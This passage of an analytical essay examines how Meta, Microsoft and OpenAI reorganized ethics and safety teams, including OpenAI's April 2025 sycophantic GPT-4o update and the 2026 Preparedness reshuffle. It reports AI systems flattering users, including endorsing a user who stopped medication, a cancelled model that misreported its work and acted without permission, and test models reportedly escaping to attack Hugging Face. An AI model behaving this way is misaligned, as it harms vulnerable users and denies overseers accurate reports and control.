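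Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta later that year. Before the 2022 midterm elections, about 60 people there worked mainly on elections while others divided their time, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. This is compatible with Bickert's statement that the company had added staff, because a larger integrity organization can still have fewer people who work mainly on elections.

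In September 2022 Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in products. The team had more than 20 members, including ethicists, and had advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*. Meta said most members would do similar work elsewhere and that future work would be more "issue-specific." Taylor (2022) reported in *Fortune* that Meta closed the team as it cut costs in response to shrinking profits and a falling share price. The financial pressure is clearer in this case than in 2020, when Facebook's revenue was nearly $86 billion.

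Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Reuters reported that most members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. They now worked with the people whose models they had been employed to question. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

By 2025 Meta was also automating the reviews that new features had to pass. Allyn and Bond's NPR report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) cites internal documents that describe plans to automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of risks and requirements to meet. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and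 that people would still handle new and complex issues.

There is a good case for automating reviews of small changes, because it gives reviewers more time for serious risks. But the automated system relies on the product team's description of its own change. Zvika Krieger, who directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that their employer doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization because automated checks had replaced some of the manual work. The cuts left fewer people to notice when a team had described a risky change as routine.

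### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, wrote company-wide rules and reviewed sensitive uses of AI. A separate team, Ethics and Society, worked closely with designers and helped product teams apply those rules, for example through exercises in which designers imagined how a product might hurt someone. This was close to embedding, although the team kept its own manager and identity.

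Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported the team's history in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization then moved most of them to other parts of Microsoft and left about seven. In a recording of a meeting about the change, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were putting "very, very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably wouldn't because the pressures remained the same. He also said the team was "evolving," with more of its work moving into product teams.

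This is more direct evidence of a commercial motive than anything in Facebook's record, because the executive who explained the reorganization linked it to launch speed. He was also responsible for AI products, so the team's staffing depended on someone whose superiors wanted faster releases. On March 6, 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was closing the team. The company was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time, so the rush to launch may not have been the only cause.

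One of the team's last disputes concerned Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned that the tool could imitate living artists and hurt their income, and suggested blocking the use of their names. It could put these concerns in writing, but other people decided what to do about them. Schiffer and Newton reported that Microsoft began testing the tool in some countries without adopting the team's proposals, though Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the warning.

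As with Facebook, it is hard to know whether a larger team would have prevented harm. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some users, mostly in long conversations. The smaller team may have been less likely to find the problem, but there is no evidence that a team of 30 would have tested such conversations or persuaded Microsoft to delay the release.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI when it closed the team, and said it had been adding responsible AI staff both there and in product groups. In its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft still described the office as setting company-wide policy and advising on high-risk uses before release. The closed team had translated general rules into design choices. One former member told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them.

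### Ethics staff who have to persuade

Interview studies suggest that this kind of work was also difficult at companies other than Facebook and Microsoft. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. The practitioners often described companies that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Nobody was clearly accountable for the work, and performance reviews often gave no credit for it, so some people did it on top of their official jobs. A volunteer who finds a problem has to convince a product team to fix it, usually while that team is trying to meet its own targets.

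*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023), the study of 25 ethics workers, explains why friendly colleagues often didn't help. Product teams organized their work around launches, so they tended to treat ethics questions as delays. Companies also rewarded measurable progress, and ethics workers had little to measure. Ethics workers therefore promoted their work by finding sympathetic colleagues and presenting ethical problems as product quality problems. This can work when a fix also improves the product, such as making a speech recognizer understand more accents, but it is much less likely to work when the right decision is to drop a popular feature.

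Workers who raised concerns too forcefully took a personal risk, and Ali and colleagues found that those from marginalized backgrounds felt this risk most. The risk may explain why some concerns never appear in a company's records. It also makes an ethics team's silence hard to interpret, since its members may have found few problems or may have learned which ones not to raise.

Like most of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, both studies rely on people's accounts of their own jobs. Most or all of the interviews took place before the rush to launch chatbots that began in late 2022. Still, the two groups of interviewees gave similar accounts, which fit the events at Facebook and Microsoft.

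Ali and colleagues also found that frequent reorganizations were particularly damaging. People without authority depend on knowing which engineer will listen and which manager owes them a favor, and a reorganization can end those relationships in a day. A product manager who changes teams still has a launch to run and engineers assigned to it, while an ethics worker may have to start again with people who have never heard of them and have no obligation to respond.

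## The ChatGPT update of April 2025, when user metrics overruled testers

Ethics workers often fail to persuade product teams because they have little to measure. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which shaped ChatGPT's tone, had the same difficulty in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The team thought something was wrong, but users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it. The decision is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a review on May 2, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

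### How return visits became important

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff cared mainly about whether their research demonstrations impressed people. Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined in 2022 to help develop products that would make money, and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the Times that this was controversial, and that colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the chatbot. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

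OpenAI was also training its models on what users liked. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that this had raised GPT-4o's daily use by what one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump." They also reported, in passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. They added that early versions trained heavily in this way did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because the model was popular.

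### How version HH won

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH clearly won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

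The Model Behavior team then gave HH the usual hands-on test, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check." The team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, but one member told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

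OpenAI describes a vaguer warning in its review. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal results. But if the people who approved the launch knew about that discussion, they overruled a fairly exact diagnosis.

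The table combines the two accounts of what OpenAI had in front of it.

| Evidence before release | Result for HH | What it could show about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability and behavior | Generally good | Little, because the tests weren't broad or deep enough |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Passed | Little, because they dealt mostly with malicious users |
| A/B test | Users preferred HH and returned more often | Flattery could raise the score |
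| Hands-on testing | Some testers thought it felt off | Testers could notice it but had no score for it |

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a case in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated the user for speaking the truth. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began returning users to an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

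### User approval counted twice

OpenAI had added a new reward signal to the update's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded afterward that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose engineers score each answer as

score = (1 − w) × m + w × u

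where m is the main reward signal, u is predicted user approval and w is the weight that engineers give to approval. An honest answer gets 8 for m and 5 for u, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes the model flatter people more. The result flips once w passes one third, although nobody has decided that flattery is good.

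The A/B test then used much the same information as training had, namely users' ratings and preferences, as evidence for release. In the example, users would prefer the flattering model by 9 to 5, so the test would repeat the mistake made in training. A test can detect such a mistake only if it measures something that training did not already reward.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant, for example, is a poor judge of the reply. Both the thumbs-up ratings and the A/B test relied on people judging answers to their own prompts.

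Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, rejected the suspicion that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He attributed the flattery to a simple training and evaluation error, and said that the leading people in the industry who train models' behavior weren't thinking about user retention at all. That may well be true of the engineers, but return visits were among the results that favored HH, so retention could influence the release even if nobody who trained the model cared about it.

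### Why the warning lost

OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release, although the Model Spec, its written rules for model behavior, discouraged flattery. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Without a score, the Model Behavior team had only its members' judgment to set against what Lambert estimated were hundreds of other signals, most of them good. He thought researchers and engineers tended to trust measurements over gut feelings. They also had some reason to doubt the team's judgment, since new models often seem odd in ways that turn out to be minor. Much as in the multitask model, OpenAI favored measurable results over the team's concern.

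Some of the missing evidence existed elsewhere in the company. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had studied how emotional use of ChatGPT affects well-being, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, but the finding still makes a rise in usage poor evidence that people are benefiting. OpenAI acknowledged in its review that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

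An A/B test also hides rare harm because it reports averages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 100,000 would include about 70 such users. If a new model harmed all 70, the average approval rating could still go up. Some of them might also return more often because of the harm, and the test would count those visits as a success.

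### The Model Behavior team's position

The team was close to the product and colleagues heard its warning, so distance from the product doesn't explain why it was overruled. The team could advise against a release but couldn't block one. OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model," without saying who had authorized the update. Georgetown Law asked who had in July 2025.

The team could talk to HH at length, which gave it better information than many of NASA's safety staff had. But according to the Times, it did so after the A/B test had shown that users preferred HH. Its members then had to argue against a popular model without a sycophancy score to support them. OpenAI describes its general process as hands-on testing followed by A/B tests, which would at least let testers form a view before anyone knew what users preferred.

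Less is known about the team's incentives. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported how the company graded the team's members or who controlled the team's budget. Later in 2025, OpenAI had the team report to the head of post-training, the stage at which engineers adjust a model's behavior. A more recent OpenAI job advertisement, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, places personality work in the team that trains the agents OpenAI sells, which is a clear case of embedding.

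The Model Behavior team handled tone and was never a separate safety team, so the case is weak evidence about whether separation protects testers. HH had also passed OpenAI's safety tests, so an independent team that relied on the same tests would have approved it too. The power to block the update would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it based on a feeling.

### The promised remedy and GPT-5

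In its review, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems such as deception, invented facts, unreliability and bad personality. It committed to acting on testers' judgment or indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These promises addressed what went wrong in April, but OpenAI didn't say who could block a release. In July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

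In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for a single flattering answer, although someone who depends on a chatbot may also report long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI rolled back only as far as GG, a version from late March, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain conversations that went on for weeks or months. The cases also don't show how many of these people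 would have had a crisis anyway.

In August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI reported that it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25 percent less often. Outside researchers agreed that it was safer. The child safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it recognized mental health problems better, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

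OpenAI added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm, to the standard safety tests for future releases only in October. On its new tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, the August version of GPT-5 had behaved as OpenAI wanted 50 percent of the time for emotional reliance and 27 percent for mental health. An October update scored 97 and 92 percent. OpenAI used the same definitions of good behavior to train the model and to test it, so those scores may overstate how well the update behaves. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o found that it gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers, a large but less dramatic improvement.

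### "Healthy engagement" and Code Orange

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement." In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It wrote that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI said it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

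This is a better aim than keeping people online, but daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had won. Someone who comes back each morning for help with spreadsheets counts the same in that measure as someone who has stopped talking to friends. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance could help tell the two apart, but this would be useful only if a bad result can outweigh good usage figures.

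In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange." He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The goal didn't break the promise made in May, since a company can grow by making its product faster or more accurate, but it gave product staff a reason to see caution as a commercial problem.

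The pressure soon affected training again. Schechner and colleagues reported that in early December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." He thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such feedback and could now use it to increase engagement. Jin later reported that OpenAI had still missed its goal of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of the year.

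### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, having originally planned to do so the previous August. Silberling (2026) noted in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Some users begged Altman to keep it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had considered how much these users liked its warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. This avoids making everyone's chatbot more flattering, but the people who choose the most warmth may include people harmed by it.

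OpenAI also still checks its safety work against user preference. When it gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier warning signs in sensitive conversations, it tested whether they made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference either way. The test was sensible, but OpenAI would face a harder choice if a safeguard worked and users disliked it.

The best evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise is that it canceled a release. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarized a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped a model planned for October 2026. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as grounds for blocking a release. It canceled this one even though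 it had expected the model to work much better without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

But scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision than the one in April 2025. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, so the safety staff had quantitative evidence for their concerns. Customers also have reason to dislike an agent that misreports its work, whereas many users had enjoyed the flattery. And OpenAI already had a strong new model to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

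Outside testers still find serious faults in how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, which had judged GPT-5 safer a year earlier, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the product had failed in five key areas.

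## OpenAI's dedicated safety teams from 2023 to 2026

The Model Behavior team adjusted a product that people were already using. OpenAI also created teams to deal with dangers from far more capable systems, some of which did not exist yet. It broke up three of these teams between May 2024 and early 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up a fourth, Preparedness, but OpenAI denies this.

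| Team | Task | Leaders | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, from July 2023 | Find ways to control AI much more capable than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Merged into research in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Miles Brundage | Split among other teams in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment, from September 2024 | Promote OpenAI's mission | Joshua Achiam | Split among other teams by February 2026 |
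| Preparedness, from October 2023 | Test models for catastrophic risks before release | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Lost its head in July 2026; OpenAI says the team still exists |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company's mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone.

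### Superalignment and its 20 percent

Engineers train models partly by having people judge their answers. This method stops working once a model's work is too complicated for people to check, and OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to find another one. Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike, the head of alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The team did research and had no product to launch.

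OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI doesn't appear to have kept this promise. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the promised amount and that the company routinely rejected its requests for more. OODAloop summarized a separate report from the same month, in which a team member said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of that amount. These denials stopped the team from doing its work and were one reason several members resigned. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's actual share was around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

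These accounts come from people on or close to the team, and the three reports may share some informants. The promise was also vague, and could mean a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity in each of the four years or a fifth in total, which would be 5 percent a year if spread evenly. Under the second reading, the team's share of OpenAI's total computing power would shrink as the company added chips. But for 5 percent to become 1 or 2 percent, that total would have had to grow two and a half to five times in the ten months the team existed. OpenAI could also have meant to deliver most of the computing power later, but that would have been an odd plan for research with a four-year deadline, and it wouldn't explain why the company turned down small requests. OpenAI probably broke the promise while the team existed, and breaking up the team removed the people most likely to claim the remaining computing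 power.

The shortage mattered because the team's research needed large models. In its best-known experiment, the team used GPT-2, a small model, to supervise the training of GPT-4, a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Researchers who can't get chips have to run such tests on weaker models and learn less about the problem they are trying to solve.

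Superalignment competed with OpenAI's products for chips, which put it under commercial pressure whether or not it was graded on ChatGPT's usage. The team may also have lost its best advocate. In November 2023 Sutskever joined the board members who fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he lost his own board seat when Altman returned within days. The team's requests for chips plausibly carried less weight after this, but this is only a guess. IBM's new businesses had also depended on a senior sponsor, but Thompson controlled some of their money himself.

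Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time." *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had lost out to new products. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organization. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint statement, calling for tight feedback, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities."

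There was a reasonable argument for the move, since a method for controlling advanced AI is of little use if the people who train the models never adopt it. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes weighed OpenAI's wish not to keep these researchers "cloistered" against critics' doubts, which he considered well founded. The merged group lost its leader within three months, when John Schulman, the co-founder who then led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August.

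Other staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought those who left had given up one by one as OpenAI turned toward products, and he described those who stayed as increasingly marginalized. His count is a rough guide to the losses because it covers more than one team and includes months after he had left.

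### Two teams that mostly gave advice

AGI Readiness worked on policy and had no tests that models had to pass. Brundage, who led the team, left in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish and partly because he wanted to be independent. He wrote that OpenAI, the other leading AI companies and the world were not ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The team's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage hadn't specified where the others would go.

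Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, resigned soon afterward. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* described her resignation as the latest in a series by senior safety staff, many of whom cited changes in the company's culture. Campbell wrote that after the team ended, she could pursue its purpose better from outside the company. Outside critics can publish freely, but they no longer see unreleased models or internal plans, so OpenAI lost internal advice and the advice available to the public was less well informed.

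Altman had announced Mission Alignment a month earlier, on September 25, and named Achiam among the leaders who would report directly to him. The team was meant to promote the company's mission across its departments. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the group's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist." A spokesperson called this a routine reorganization for a fast-moving company. Achiam resigned that July after nine years at OpenAI.

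Mission Alignment reported directly to the chief executive and lasted less than a year and a half. Such a reporting line helps a team get heard, but the chief executive can also disband the team whenever other work seems more urgent. Mission Alignment's seven members would also have been easy to reassign without delaying anything else, because they managed no engineers and had no decisions to sign off on.

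### Preparedness before the merger

Preparedness was the safety team most directly involved in product releases. Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023 to test models before release for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its tests fed into OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the written policy on severe risks. A bad test result could delay a launch, whereas Superalignment worked on future systems and could miss a deadline without affecting one.

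OpenAI's Preparedness team had trouble keeping a leader. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company gave Mądry another job in research in July 2024. Candela took over and stepped down the following spring. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI then consolidated governance of preparedness work under an internal advisory group chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who led safety teams at the company. Ten months later, in February 2026, OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, a post he held for about five months.

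OpenAI also argues for learning about safety from its products, which helps explain why it didn't protect separate teams more carefully. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, engineers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use and misuse the current one. This makes staff who work on current models look more useful and a team that only prepares for a distant emergency look less so.

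OpenAI cited GPT-2, the 2019 language model it had at first held back for fear of misuse, as an example of the older, more cautious approach. Brundage, who had worked on that release, accused the company in Fortune (2025) of rewriting its history, because it had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, much as it now recommended. He also objected to treating people with concerns as alarmists unless they can show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, a burden of proof that NASA's engineers had also faced during Columbia's flight.

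Gradual progress is more useful for finding common faults than for preventing rare disasters. Engineers can learn from millions of conversations where a chatbot flatters people, but a company can't learn to prevent an engineered epidemic by waiting for the first one. It also needs people to test for harms that haven't happened, which was the Preparedness team's job.

### The reorganization of July 2026

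Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, told staff in early July 2026 that he was leaving. His group had covered model alignment, the rules used to reward models in training, and the Preparedness tests, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and head of alignment. Her title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese.

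In his memo, Chen gave speed as the reason. He wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them after much shorter cycles, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." In a separate statement, he said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Other senior people concerned with risk or ethics left that summer. Agarwal left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, in August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* described her as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. The commercial side also lost leaders, including the chief revenue officer. A source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leadership before the IPO (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). That account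 doesn't show that OpenAI singled out safety, although a team with a new head has to rebuild its influence whatever the reason for the change. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of an effort to cut back safety procedures and launch faster.

### What happened to Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that models under test had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story. OpenAI then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety." In *OpenAI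 denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for its earlier version and said the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial.

The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest:

- OpenAI still assesses its models for catastrophic risks.
- Different senior people are responsible for biological risks and for cyber risks.
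- Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team. The Financial Times described responsibilities passing to senior staff in existing teams, while OpenAI describes a team whose subject leaders report to the same person. Both descriptions could fit the same people if, for example, the biology testers sit with the engineers who train models but report to Jain.

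Who can assign the testers' time matters more than the team's name. Suppose four cyber specialists are halfway through a test when the engineers beside them need help finishing a model. Jain could keep them on the test if the decision were hers, but if an engineering manager decides, the test might stop even though the organization chart still shows a Preparedness team. In its statement, OpenAI specified whom the subject leaders report to, but not who controls their staff and computing power.

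OpenAI named no successor after Scandinaro moved, so the most junior person responsible for all of the catastrophic risks together is now Jain, who also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

### The case for integration

Brockman defended the changes, saying that OpenAI's technical progress required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. On this view, safety staff who work beside a model's developers can change the model while that is still easy, whereas a distant team finds problems too late.

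Shorter release cycles make this argument stronger. Three weeks of testing takes up a quarter of a 12-week cycle but three quarters of a four-week one. A separate team that waits for a finished model must then rush its tests or delay every release. Testers who know the training plan can prepare in advance and try early versions.

The Next Web, though mostly critical, gave another reason to split up the work. A central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on," because the people who write the assessments don't build the model. Many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for that reason. Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri's study of technology acquisitions also supports closer ties when two groups' work is highly interdependent, as safety training and model training are.

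The strongest evidence for the new structure is that OpenAI still held models back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on August 18 it was pausing some work because its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. In the fall, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions would be hard to explain if the merger had silenced the safety staff.

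The evidence that the merger led to these two decisions is weaker. OpenAI didn't reveal who made the August decision, and the tests and danger thresholds dated from before July. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face. Both decisions also had supporting test results, which the testers' warning in April 2025 lacked.

### The whole picture and the unwelcome finding

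Splitting safety work by subject can hide a danger that spans more than one subject. Suppose the biology leader finds that a model can give expert help with an experiment but lacks some confidential data that a dangerous version would need. The cyber leader finds that the same model can break into poorly defended networks, though not well-protected ones. Both correctly report results below the company's limit. A model that can steal the missing data from a poorly defended laboratory may be more dangerous than either report suggests. Someone has to consider the two findings together and have enough time and staff to test the combination.

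OpenAI has since put Jain above all the subject leaders, which partly answers The Next Web's complaint that no single team "now holds the whole picture." She can see the whole picture if the leaders bring her their detailed results, but not if they send only a pass or a fail.

Defending an unwelcome finding is a different problem. Before July, the head of Preparedness was a known person whose main job was to say whether a model was too dangerous, and outsiders could ask afterward what that person had advised. Now a cyber leader takes a bad result to Jain, and Jain takes it to Glaese, who is responsible for both safety and research. If the result would delay a model that Glaese's researchers have spent months on, she has to weigh it against her own group's work. Michael Griffin warned at NASA that one side will always dominate under a single chain of command.

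Glaese may be the right person to make that judgment, since she led alignment before her promotion. But the protection then depends on her rather than on the structure, and her successor could have spent their career making models more capable. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders have lasted two years or less in their posts, so the next change may come soon.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned that fall and explained why in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quoted his view that his colleagues were capable and well-meaning, but that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next." Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was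 tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

Robinson was writing about the company's pace and care, not simply arguing for restoring the old teams. But backup layers need some independence from each other. If two checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous faults, at random and independently, only 1 percent get past both. If the second check uses the same tests and assumptions as the first, it will miss nearly the same faults, and close to 10 percent will still get through. Testers who work inside the development team may come to share its blind spots. A company could use both kinds of testers, with an early check inside the development team and a later one by people outside it.

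### Research leaders and product metrics

OpenAI moved its safety teams into research, whereas Meta and Microsoft had moved similar staff into product groups. A product manager is usually responsible for launches, users or revenue, while a research leader may care more about whether a method works and may have the technical knowledge to understand why a safety result matters. Safety researchers also need the same models, tools and chips as other researchers, so sharing a department with them can save a lot of negotiation.

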